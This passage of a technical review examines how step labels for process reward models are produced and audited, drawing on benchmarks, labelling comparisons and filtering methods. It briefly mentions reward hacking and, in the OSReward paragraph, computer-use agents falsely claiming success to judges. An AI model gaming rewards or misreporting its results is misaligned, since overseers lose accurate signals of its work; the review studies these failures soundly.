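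Benchmark builders handle disagreement by having several people label each solution and dropping the solutions they can't agree on. The ProcessBench team discarded about 30% of its solutions during annotation, with disagreement as a main reason. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded about 15% when building *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Three people looked for the first error in each solution and explained any they found. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their labels, over two rounds. The team dropped a solution if there was still no majority, or if its final answer was wrong but the labelers had found no error.

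Even after these discussions, some of the remaining labels were decided by two votes out of three. People agreed more often that a solution was flawless than on where a flawed one went wrong. In physics, all three agreed on 93.4% of the flawless solutions and 79.9% of the flawed ones. For problems that mix several kinds of logical reasoning, the figures were 80.5% and 63.5%.

Dropping disputed solutions makes a benchmark cleaner but probably easier. An annotator labelling training data has to label the disputed solutions too, so its real accuracy is likely to be lower than its benchmark score. Some evidence for this comes from OSReward, a study of computer-use agents. Sun and colleagues kept the disputed runs, had two senior reviewers settle them, and built a hard subset mostly from those runs. The best judge scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard subset, and every other judge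 fell by at least 20 points. Some of the drop occurred because the hard subset has a larger share of failed runs and most of the judges were lenient.

### Newer models on harder tests

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested annotators on much harder material. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps of the 200 resulting solutions. A step counts as correct only if it is true and properly justified, and any step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong.

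The table gives two scores, both calculated like ProcessBench F1. The first is for judging every step, where a coin flip would score 50. The second is for identifying the first error.

| Model | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
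| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Developers have used the two general-purpose models at the bottom to produce training data for PRMs. Their low scores don't mean that those data are bad, because the models were labelling easier problems. But a good score on easier problems doesn't reliably predict a good score on this test. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 here. The weaker models approved nearly every step, so they judged correct steps accurately but caught almost no errors.

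The prompt also made a large difference. The first-error scores in the table come from asking directly for the first error. When Pandit and colleagues instead asked for a verdict on every step and took the first step marked wrong as the answer, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. Some weaker models got worse; the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

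The published scores include both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies, which is enough to calculate each one. Based on its verdicts on every step, GPT-5 accepted about 86% of the flawless solutions and flagged about 94% of the flawed ones, but it identified the correct first error in only 68% of the flawed ones. In about a quarter of the flawed solutions, then, it detected an error but put the first one in the wrong place. The 68% figure is the relevant one for a developer who cuts solutions off at the first error.

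Longer reasoning helped more than repeated attempts. gpt-oss-120B's score for judging every step rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts was not meaningfully better than a single attempt.

All three models that wrote the solutions were better at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than errors by the other two, which supports having a stronger model label a weaker one's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. An annotator's accuracy therefore depends on whose solutions it labels, and an audit on one policy's solutions may not hold for another's.

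### Errors that annotators still miss

When language models grade proofs, they often miss claims that have too little support. Pandit and colleagues examined the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open-weight model, on olympiad problems. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held for a single value, then treated it as true for every input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and covered only one of them. Seed-OSS-36B approved both steps, but the human experts rejected them. Both errors are omissions, which are harder to notice than false statements.

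LSR-Ben has results for models from 2026. With extended thinking turned off, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 63.8 across the nine science and logic subjects, compared with 83.4 on ProcessBench, and the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 averaged 50.1, compared with 72.7. Turning extended thinking on raised GPT-5.5 to 58.9 on LSR-Ben but Gemini 3.8 Flash only to 64.4. Both models are much stronger than the annotators of 2024, yet they still disagree with people about many solutions outside mathematics.

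Sun and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in LSR-Ben by type. A knowledge error relies on a false belief about the world, and a factual error contradicts the problem statement. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions in which each model, with thinking off, flagged a correct step before the first error ("early") or reached that error and did not flag it ("missed").

| First error | GPT-5.5, early | GPT-5.5, missed | Gemini 3.8 Flash, early | Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed |
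|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 34.3 | 15.5 | 18.4 | 32.9 |
| Factual | 39.2 | 10.8 | 19.9 | 20.5 |
| Computation | 34.5 | 43.2 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Logic | 44.0 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 22.8 |
| All types | 41.7 | 18.1 | 24.3 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.5 missed few errors overall, but mostly because it flagged steps too early. It identified the correct step in only about 40% of the flawed solutions. It did worst on computation errors, missing 43.2% of them. Extended thinking might help with computation errors in particular, since it gives the model space to work through calculations, but the breakdown by error type covers only runs without extended thinking. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the correct step in about half the flawed solutions and did worst on knowledge errors.

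The best four PRMs in the same test showed a different pattern, missing an average of 52.7% of first errors and 67.2% of knowledge errors. Two of the four were trained only on mathematics. Three have only seven or eight billion parameters, so they presumably have less general knowledge to check a claim against. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth, with 72 billion parameters, missed 72.5% of knowledge errors.

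OSReward shows one way a capable model can miss errors when it judges computer-use agents. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions from the input, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge received altered only 5–7%, no more than the 6–9% that changed when they reran the same judge with some randomness. The judges relied mainly on the agent's own account, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success often passed. A written solution to a mathematics problem is entirely the policy's own account, so an annotator that doesn't redo the calculation could be misled in the same way.

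### Small error rates in long solutions

False alarms add up as solutions get longer. If an annotator wrongly flags each correct step with probability f, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a flawless solution of n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If errors are independent, an annotator that wrongly flags 3% of correct steps would flag at least one step in 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, of fully correct 20-step solutions.

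A labeler could realistically fault 3% of correct steps. Flawless solutions in LSR-Ben average about 13 steps, and at that length a 3% error rate per step would cause the labeler to fault 33% of solutions, if errors are independent. GPT-5.5, with thinking off, faulted about 31% of the flawless solutions. Gemini 3.8 Flash faulted about 13%, which corresponds to roughly 1% per step.

Assuming that mistakes are independent makes the result too pessimistic for some annotators. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 wrongly flagged at least 5.7% of the correct steps. The average solution there has about nine steps, and independent mistakes at that rate would have led GPT-5 to fault about 41% of flawless solutions of that length. It faulted only about 14% of all flawless solutions, so its false alarms must have been concentrated in certain solutions. This concentration means that fewer flawless solutions are faulted,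 but it also suggests that the false alarms have a pattern, and a student can learn a systematic error more easily than a random one.

Under first-error labelling, a single false alarm also removes good data. If the annotator wrongly flags step 5 of a flawless 20-step solution, the software labels that step as wrong and deletes the 15 correct steps after it.

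## Experiments that change only the annotator

An audit measures the labels themselves, but a developer also needs to know how good a PRM they produce. The most direct test is to label one set of solutions by two methods and train two students that are alike in everything else. If X is the set of solutions and A and B are two annotators, then

effect of the labels = score(student trained on X with A's labels) − score(student trained on X with B's labels)

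Both students train on the same problems, solutions and step boundaries, and start from the same network with the same training settings, so none of these can explain a gap between them.

To isolate the annotator's effect, the training sets must contain the same solutions as well as the same amount of data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained separate PRMs on 400,000 samples from each of three datasets: PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and a filtered combination of the two. The combination gave the best results in best-of-N, but the three sets contain different solutions. The full combination has about 1.2 million samples, nearly the sum of its sources (800,000 and 445,000), so the filter can't have removed much. The combination's advantage may come from mixing two kinds of solutions rather than from better labels.

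### The same 860,000 solutions, labelled twice

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team took 860,000 solutions written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models and labelled them in two ways. For the Monte Carlo labels, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models continued each solution from every step. For the other set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the solutions and judged the steps. The process reward model trained on the Monte Carlo labels reached an F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on the judge's labels reached 46.5.

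The 6.4-point gap is an average over four problem sets on which the students behaved very differently. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions in which each student found the first error ("found") and the percentage of flawless solutions it approved ("approved").

| Problems | Monte Carlo, found | Monte Carlo, approved | Judge, found | Judge, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 62.3 | 91.2 | 44.0 | 99.0 |
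| MATH (competition) | 35.2 | 71.9 | 33.5 | 94.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7 | 41.3 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 12.1 | 54.4 | 22.3 | 95.4 |

On grade-school problems, Monte Carlo labels produced the better student, with an F1 of 74.0 against 60.9 for the other. On OlympiadBench, the same student marked errors in more than half of the error-free solutions, and its F1 was 19.4 against the other student's 39.4. This would be expected if the models writing the continuations often failed on hard problems, because correct steps would then be labeled wrong and the student would learn to mark difficult steps as wrong. False alarms also reduce the share of errors found, since a student that flags step 2 gets no credit for an error at step 5.

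The student trained on the judge's labels made the opposite mistake. It approved at least 94% of the flawless solutions in every set but located the first error in fewer than half of the flawed ones, even on grade-school problems. A developer who needs a PRM for easy arithmetic could reasonably prefer the Monte Carlo labels, despite their lower average score.

The experiment changed the model as well as the labelling method. The Monte Carlo labels came from models specialised in mathematics, and the judge's labels came from a general-purpose model. Using the same model for both sets of labels would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

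On a larger set of 3 million samples, Zhang and colleagues kept the continuations fixed and changed only the rule for turning them into labels. When they counted a step as correct if any of its eight continuations succeeded, the student's F1 was 40.2. F1 fell steadily as the threshold became stricter, reaching 29.5 at 7/8. This 10.7-point drop is larger than the gap between Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels. The main comparison used the most lenient rule, so it showed Monte Carlo labelling at its best. The judge's labels came from a single prompt, and a better prompt might have widened the gap.

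The 3 million samples are also evidence on whether more data can make up for poor labels. The student trained on them scored 40.2, almost the same as the 40.1 scored by the student trained on 860,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more Monte Carlo data helps, because the student trained on their 860,000 solutions scored higher than the one trained on Math-Shepherd's 440,000, which scored 28.9. But the two sets also differ in which models wrote the solutions and which continued them, so the gap may not be due to size.

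### The student with human labels

The team trained a third student on 264,000 samples from PRM800K, and it scored 56.5, ten points above the student trained on the judge's labels. Both the solutions and the labels changed, so the gap can't be credited to human labels alone. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, and many of its solutions are wrong answers that OpenAI's team picked because they had convinced an earlier PRM. Such solutions may teach a student more than ordinary ones, regardless of who labels them.

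Such effects can be large. Students trained on the two Monte Carlo datasets scored 11.2 points apart, although both datasets used the same labelling method. The ten-point lead of the student trained on human labels could therefore come from the labels, the solutions or both. To find out, someone would have to label the PRM800K solutions with the judge and train a student on those labels.

Best-of-8 ranked the three students in the opposite order from ProcessBench. The student with Monte Carlo labels selected a correct answer 65.9% of the time, the student with the judge's labels 65.3% and the student with human labels 64.9%. A majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences are small. About two thirds of the gap between Monte Carlo and judge comes from one of the seven problem sets, Minerva Math (41.9% against 39.0%). The two rankings differ partly because best-of-8 counts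 a right answer as correct even when the reasoning behind it is bad.

So how good a label source looks depends on the test. Gadetsky and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn high scores without solving problems better. Their PRM learns from a judge's probabilities instead of step labels or reference answers, and it resisted reward hacking better than a supervised PRM trained on the same dataset.

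### A million steps of self-correcting reasoning

Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the long solutions of reasoning models. They took eight solutions to each training problem, nearly a million steps in all, and had the policy that wrote them continue from every step eight times. They trained one student on labels from these continuations and a second on the same solutions with labels from a reasoning model, apparently o1. They then used both students to choose among solutions to 500 MATH problems. Some of these solutions came from the Qwen policy that had produced the training data, and others came from a Llama policy fine-tuned in the same way.

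| Candidates per problem | Qwen policy, Monte Carlo | Qwen policy, judge | Llama policy, Monte Carlo | Llama policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.2% | 78.6% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| 16 | 75.8% | 77.6% | 37.0% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 78.6% | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| 64 | 76.0% | 78.6% | 43.6% | 51.8% |

With 64 candidates, the judge's labels were worth 2.6 points for the Qwen policy and 8.2 for the Llama policy, or 13 and 41 problems out of 500. If the two results in each pair were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.7 points for Qwen and 3.1 for Llama. The Llama result is therefore fairly secure. The Qwen result is less so, although the judge's labels led at every number of candidates. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 79.2% instead of 78.6% for what seems to be the same student, a difference of three problems.)

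Yang and colleagues see the larger gap on Llama's solutions as a sign that the judge's labels transfer better between policies. The Monte Carlo labels recorded what the Qwen policy could do from each step, which is less relevant to a solution by Llama. That is plausible, but the data don't exclude a simpler explanation. The Llama policy is much weaker, so more of its candidates are wrong and a good selector has more opportunity to help.

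Another weakness of the test is that Yang and colleagues ranked each solution by the score of its last step, where the two kinds of labels differ least. The judge labels that step by its final answer alone, and Monte Carlo labelling will usually do the same, because a finished solution leaves little to continue. The students' final scores can still differ because of what they learned from earlier steps, but the test doesn't show which student is better at finding an error in the middle of a solution.

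The experiment also compared a very strong annotator with a weak one. The continuations came from a seven-billion-parameter model, while Zhang and colleagues used a family of models with up to 72 billion parameters. Labels from the larger model might have produced better results here too.

The Monte Carlo labels took 23,000 GPU-hours, or roughly ten GPU-seconds per continuation and more than 80 per label. Yang and colleagues describe labelling with a judge as much more efficient but don't report how much compute it takes.

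### Why labels carry a trace of the model that made them

Yang and colleagues also tested how much a Monte Carlo label depends on the model that writes the continuations. They took 1,000 solutions by the Qwen policy and had the Qwen and Llama policies each label every step. The two models gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

A step is either correct or not, so whenever two labels disagree, one of them is wrong. The two models disagree on 21% of steps, so their error rates must add up to at least 21%, and at least one model must be wrong on 10.5% of steps or more. The true rates could be much higher, because this calculation leaves out steps that both models labeled incorrectly.

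Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. If continuations from a step succeed 10% of the time, the probability that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so two runs of the same model would label that step differently about half the time. Yang and colleagues do not report a second run with the same model, which would have shown how much of the 21% is due to the difference between models.

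But there is also a reason to expect a lasting difference. The quantity that Monte Carlo labelling estimates is

cₜ = P_θ(correct final answer | x, s₁, …, sₜ)

where θ stands for the weights of the model that writes the continuations and the other symbols are as before. Whether step t is correct does not depend on θ, but cₜ does. More continuations would give a better estimate of cₜ without removing that dependence.

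*SCAN* compares Monte Carlo labels from several models with the human labels on ProcessBench solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put the first error in the wrong place, or was wrong about whether there was one, in 56.2% of cases, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct in 51.8%. When a model rarely solved a problem, it tended to place the error too early. Qwen also placed many errors too late, mostly on problems it could solve easily, where it could correct the policy's mistake. Llama's late placements were spread more evenly over easy and hard problems.

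A stronger model is not always a better source of Monte Carlo labels, because it makes fewer false alarms on hard problems but may miss more errors on easy ones. *SCAN* concludes that the model's ability should match the difficulty of the problem.

A judge's labels also depend on its weights. A judge can catch a mistake in a step only if it has the knowledge to recognise it and does the necessary checking, and judges differ in both. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had different weaknesses on LSR-Ben, would miss different mistakes when labelling a training set.

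The student cannot separate the annotator's biases from the actual correctness of the steps. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's score equals the probability that the annotator would label such a step correct. If the annotator always labels a certain kind of incorrect step as correct, the training objective rewards the student for doing the same.

### How much the annotator's strength matters

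Few published experiments vary only the annotator's strength. Yang and colleagues were well placed to run one, since they had already audited labels from three annotators of very different accuracy. Training the same student on each set of labels would have shown how much of the difference in accuracy carries over to the PRM. The paper leaves smaller annotators to future work.

*ScalePRM* reports the most direct test. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, labelled the solutions with one of two annotators, and trained students that also started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The stronger annotator was Qwen3-32B and the weaker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself, so in the weaker condition the same model wrote the solutions, labelled them and was the student's starting point.

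The team also varied how often the annotator checked each solution. In the voting condition, it checked each one 16 times, and each step received the majority label. The students learned to output verdicts without explanations, and the table gives their F1 on ProcessBench.

| Labelling | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Majority of 16 checks | 65.1 | 67.5 |

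Replacing the weaker annotator with the stronger one raised the student's score by 2.1 points with one check and by 2.4 points with voting over sixteen checks. Voting helped more, adding 3.3 points for the weaker annotator and 3.6 for the stronger one. Sixteen checks by the weaker annotator produced a better student than one check by the stronger annotator, though the sixteen checks probably used several times as much computation.

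Voting removes mistakes that an annotator makes only some of the time. In *ScalePRM*, people labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 76% of the labels from single checks and 89% of those from voting. If the mistakes in single checks were independent, a majority vote of 16 checks would be wrong on only about 2% of steps. The 11% disagreement that remains after voting must therefore come mainly from mistakes that the annotator repeats across checks, along with any mistakes by the people. The stronger annotator's advantage didn't shrink with voting, which suggests that it makes fewer of these repeated mistakes. This inference is tentative because it depends on differences of about two points between single training runs.

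With only two annotators, the experiment can't show whether the benefit continues as annotators get stronger. The two also come from different generations of Qwen models, so they differ in more than size. And a student may learn labels more easily when they come from the model it started from, which would make the weaker annotator look better than it is.

*ScalePRM* also tested the effect of showing the annotator the reference answer, which the VersaPRM audit had not separated from the effect of the grading instructions. With the answer in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's labels produced a student that scored 66.4. The paper emphasises that this is below the 67.5 from voting, and attributes the shortfall to the reference answer biasing the annotator, which accepts flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and rejects sound ones when it is wrong. However, the annotator seems to have checked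 each solution only once when shown the answer, and the student trained on single checks without the answer scored 63.9. If so, the answer helped by 2.5 points at an equal number of checks, and by 3.4 for students that also learned to write explanations. This kind of bias may still exist, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it. A fair comparison with voting would use sixteen checks with the answer shown.

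Outside PRMs, *RANGER* (2026) varied the strength of a model that supplies rewards. Its agent searches for information in graphs, and a "mentor" model scores the relevance of the paths it retrieves during reinforcement learning. Replacing a 24-billion-parameter mentor with an 8-billion-parameter one made the agent substantially worse, below the baseline. A 128-billion-parameter mentor was only marginally better than the 24-billion-parameter one. The smallest mentor gave the highest rewards, much like the weak annotators in the audits that approved nearly every step, and the largest was the strictest.

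*RANGER* suggests that the benefit of a larger mentor levels off. Three mentors are too few to establish that, and the mentor rewards the agent directly, with no student trained on its labels. But the result fits the modest gains in *ScalePRM*. When a stronger annotator stops helping probably depends on the task, since a model that reliably checks grade-school arithmetic may still be a poor judge of olympiad proofs.

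### What a gap between students leaves open

These experiments compare students with each other, so they can't show whether a student learned to find errors that its annotator misses. Suppose an annotator finds the first error in 60 of 100 flawed solutions and its student finds it in 50. All 50 could be among the annotator's 60, in which case the student has only copied part of the annotator's skill. Or 10 could be among the 40 the annotator missed. The student's accuracy is the same in both cases, and so is its lead over a student trained on other labels.

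A student could find errors its annotator misses by using mathematical ability it had before training on step labels. The Qwen team's students began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was already good at mathematics, and the training may have taught them to apply that ability to checking solutions. Both students in a comparison start with the same ability, so a gap between them doesn't measure how much it contributed. Finding that out requires comparing the annotator's own verdicts with the student's on each test solution.

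## The trained reward model measured against its annotator

A PRM can be better at finding errors than the model that labelled its training data. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge. Zhang and colleagues released two PRMs trained on a filtered set of its labels, which scored 73.5 (7B) and 78.3 (72B). A 7B PRM that they trained on the raw labels scored 46.5, which is consistent with it having only copied its annotator imperfectly.

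### Errors that the annotator misses

The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions in which each model located the first error ("found") and the percentage of error-free solutions in which it flagged no errors ("approved").

| Problems | Annotator, found | Annotator, approved | 7B student, found | 7B student, approved | 72B student, found | 72B student, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
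| GSM8K | 62.8 | 96.9 | 72.0 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 97.9 |
| MATH | 46.3 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 92.6 | 55.7 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 82.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 36.6 | 90.9 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 64.8 | 78.8 |

On Omni-MATH, the annotator located the first error in 36.6% of flawed solutions and the 7B student in 55.2%. So in at least 18.6% of flawed solutions, the student located a first error that the annotator missed or put in the wrong place, which it could not have done by only copying the annotator. On MATH, the corresponding minimum is 21.7%.

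The students also raised more false alarms on the harder problems, so they may have found some of the extra errors by flagging steps more readily, but that can't explain most of the difference. On MATH, the 7B student located the first error 21.7 points more often than its annotator and scored only 2.7 points lower on error-free solutions. On GSM8K, the 72B student beat its annotator on both measures.

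The best-of-8 results are similar, but the gaps are smaller. Zhang and colleagues had the annotator choose among eight solutions, either by marking every step and taking the solution with the highest share of correct steps, or by comparing solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament. With solutions from a 7B policy, the annotator picked a correct one 65.5% of the time by marking steps and 66.6% by tournament, compared with 67.6% for the 7B student and 69.3% for the 72B student. With a 72B policy, the 7B student still beat the annotator (69.9% against 69.0% and 67.7%) but did slightly worse than a majority vote (70.2%).

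### How consensus filtering works

The team filtered the labels by consensus, keeping only the solutions on which two labelling methods agreed about the first error. The procedure has five steps.

1. Qwen mathematics models write six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems with known answers, and software splits the solutions at blank lines.
2. Monte Carlo labelling, with eight continuations per step, gives one first-error label: the earliest step from which no continuation reaches the reference answer.
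3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer. It reviews the steps in writing and stops at the first error.
4. Software compares the two results and keeps the solution if both methods name the same step, or if neither finds an error.
5. The student trains on the remaining solutions, cut off after the first error.

In the algebra solution where the policy lost a sign at step 3, the annotator marks that step as wrong. If all eight continuations keep x = −1, Monte Carlo labelling also marks it as wrong, and the solution stays in the training set. If one continuation corrects the sign, Monte Carlo labelling accepts step 3, and the filter discards the solution even though the annotator was right.

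The filter uses evidence that the annotator did not have, because Monte Carlo labels depend on the reference answer. Suppose a solution ends in a wrong answer and the annotator approves every step. Continuations from the last step can change almost nothing, so they will usually fail to reach the reference answer too, and Monte Carlo labelling will mark an error somewhere. The two methods then disagree, and the filter discards the solution. The filter should therefore remove most of the flawed solutions that the annotator approved because it missed the mistake.

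The filter often discards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, even when the annotator has correctly identified the error. The policy got from the faulty step to the right answer once, so at least one of eight continuations will often do the same. Monte Carlo labelling then finds no error, which conflicts with the annotator's label, and the filter discards the solution. The filtered data should therefore contain few examples of this kind. Even so, the released 7B student identified the faulty step in 53.9% of the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, averaged over the four problem sets, compared with 26.2% for the student trained on raw labels. The released student seems to have learned what errors look like from solutions with wrong answers and recognised similar errors in solutions with right ones.

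### What the filter contributed

The team ran the filter on two sets of solutions and got very different results. All the students in the table started from a 7B model.

| Training set | Labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| 860,000 solutions | Monte Carlo, hard | 40.1 |
| 860,000 solutions | Annotator | 46.5 |
| 350,000 of these, after filtering | Hard | 46.3 |
| 3 million solutions | Monte Carlo, hard | 40.2 |
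| 3 million solutions | Monte Carlo, soft | 40.2 |
| 1.5 million of these, after filtering | Hard | 66.5 |
| 1.5 million of these, after filtering | Soft | 49.3 |

On the smaller set, filtering reduced the amount of data needed but did not produce a better student than training on the annotator's raw labels. On the larger set, it raised the score of the student trained on hard labels by 26.3 points, above the annotator's score. Zhang and colleagues present both results as support for the filter and do not explain why it led to a score of 46.3 in one case and 66.5 in the other.

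The obvious explanation for the jump is more data, since the larger filtered set has more than four times as many solutions. Without the filter, going from 860,000 to 3 million solutions made no difference, but wrong labels may have kept the extra data from helping. The two sets may also differ in their problems or solutions, as the filter kept about 41% of the smaller set and 50% of the larger. Training a student on a random 350,000 of the 1.5 million filtered solutions would show how much of the jump is due to size.

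The table also lacks a student trained on the annotator's labels alone for the 3 million solutions, and this omission matters more for the question of copying. Without that run, the 26.3-point gain can only be measured against Monte Carlo labels. On the smaller set, the filter did not improve on the annotator's labels alone. The annotator's raw labels on the 3 million solutions might also have produced a student scoring in the sixties, which would have outscored its annotator without any filter.

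The released 7B student scored 73.5, seven points higher still, apparently with the same recipe. The paper does not explain this increase either.

The gap between hard and soft labels is easier to explain. With hard labels, both methods agree on the label of every step that survives the filter. With soft labels, the annotator only helps decide which solutions to keep, and the student is still trained on the success rate of the continuations. If three of eight continuations from a correct step succeed, the student's target for that step is 0.375. A student that matched this target exactly would mark the step as an error at a threshold of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that eight continuations are too few for a precise estimate. In best-of-8, filtering raised the student trained on hard labels from 65.4% to 67.2% and left the one trained on soft labels at 65.4%.

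Unlike the annotator, which is a generalist, the students began as Qwen2.5-Math models, which specialise in solving mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct judged poorly when only prompted, scoring 45.5 on ProcessBench and locating 19.0% of the first errors on Omni-MATH. After training on the filtered labels, the same network scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. This supports the idea that step labels teach a student to apply mathematics it already knows.

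The specialist, the annotator and the larger student all have 72 billion parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. Training the annotator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the filtered labels would help separate the other causes. If it also reached the high seventies, the labels would explain most of the larger student's advantage over the annotator, but if it stayed near 61, starting from the specialist would explain more of it.

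### ThinkPRM and its human filter

*Process Reward Models That Think* filters its annotator's output against human labels. The annotator, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team called QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote step-by-step verifications of solutions from PRM800K. The researchers kept a verification only if every verdict matched the human label, the format was correct, and the length was no more than 4,096 tokens. They stopped once they had kept 1,000 verifications, which contain about 8,100 step verdicts.

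The best of the resulting students, ThinkPRM-14B, started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1. The table shows F1 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. These scores are for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, which is easier than locating the first error, so they can't be compared with the ProcessBench scores above.

| Model | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
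|---|---|---|
| Annotator, standard prompt | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| Annotator, best of three prompts | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| Student before training, standard prompt | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| Student before training, best of three prompts | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 87.3 | 85.7 |

ThinkPRM-14B beat its annotator by 21.9 and 16.7 points even when the annotator had its best prompt. However, the student was already better than the annotator at this task before it was trained on any verifications, although the annotator had more than twice as many parameters.

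Much of the gain from training seems to come from the model giving a usable verdict more often. Untrained reasoning models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Before training, the student model with its best prompt gave no usable verdict on 17.0% of the OlympiadBench solutions and 17.9% of the Omni-MATH ones. After training, it failed to give one on 2.3% of each. Dividing each score by the share of usable verdicts gives an estimate of accuracy when the model does reach a verdict, assuming that unusable verdicts count as wrong and were spread evenly.

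| Model | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator, best prompt | 80 | 83 |
| Student before training, best prompt | 94 | 93 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 89 | 88 |

The adjustment makes the untrained models look better than they are, because they probably failed most often on the hardest solutions. Still, it suggests that the 1,000 verifications mainly taught the student to complete a check and state the result. The adjustment also cuts the student's lead over its annotator by more than half.

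The researchers also trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own filtered verifications, which is a cleaner test because the annotator and student are the same model. Its scores rose to 73.1 and 73.2, which are 7.7 and 4.2 points higher than with its best prompt. It had no stronger model to learn from, so the improvement must come from the filtering of its outputs and from practice in the format.

An ablation shows that how the verifications are selected matters. The researchers trained a student with 1.5 billion parameters on each of two larger training sets. One had 65,000 verifications in which every verdict matched the human labels. The other had 128,000, selected only by whether the verdict on the last step agreed with the correctness of the final answer. The student trained on the 128,000 was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions to 100 MATH problems, despite having almost twice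 as much data. Selection by final answer lets through verifications that blame the wrong step, and the student then learns to make the same kind of mistake.

Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych object in *SPARE* that such filters rely on the labels the method is meant to replace. ThinkPRM and R-PRM both compare the annotator's verdicts with PRM800K, a set of human step labels for mathematics, and few other subjects have a similar dataset. The objection is sound for a developer who wants a PRM for law or chemistry and has no human step labels. It is weaker in mathematics, because the labels exist and ThinkPRM needed few of them. Its 1,000 verifications used only about 1% of PRM800K, although the researchers also needed human labels to reject those that failed.

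*Process Reward Models That Think* suggests, but doesn't test, using Monte Carlo labels where human labels are missing. This would turn the method into a form of consensus filtering. Filtering by final answers produced a worse student, so filtering by noisy step labels might too. Rizvi and colleagues instead propose comparing each step with a complete reference solution. That avoids human step labels, but worked solutions are harder to obtain than final answers.

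The human filter also changes what it means for a reward model to outperform its annotator, because the model has learned from both the annotator's labels and the people who removed the annotator's mistakes.

### Ways past the annotator

An annotator can label steps more accurately when it has the reference answer. Models don't see that answer on ProcessBench, so the annotator's score there measures its unaided ability. If the annotator had the answer while labelling, as VersaPRM's did, the reward model learned from better-informed judgments than the ones ProcessBench tests. The *ScalePRM* results suggest that this produces a better reward model. Also testing the annotator with the answer in its prompt would show whether the reward model outperforms the annotator under the conditions in which it labelled the data.

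An independent filter removes labels that another method disputes. This works best when the two methods make mistakes for different reasons, as Monte Carlo labelling and a judge do, because they then rarely pick the same wrong step. Chen and colleagues instead keep steps where several language models agree on the error's location. Such agreement is weaker evidence, since models with similar training can overlook the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues' filter uses both reference answers and an independent method, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

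Random errors can also cancel out during training, without any filter. Suppose the annotator approves a recognisable kind of wrong step 30% of the time, at random. The student's best prediction for such steps is 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5 it rejects all of them, while the annotator rejects only 70%. Mistakes that the annotator makes every time don't cancel out.

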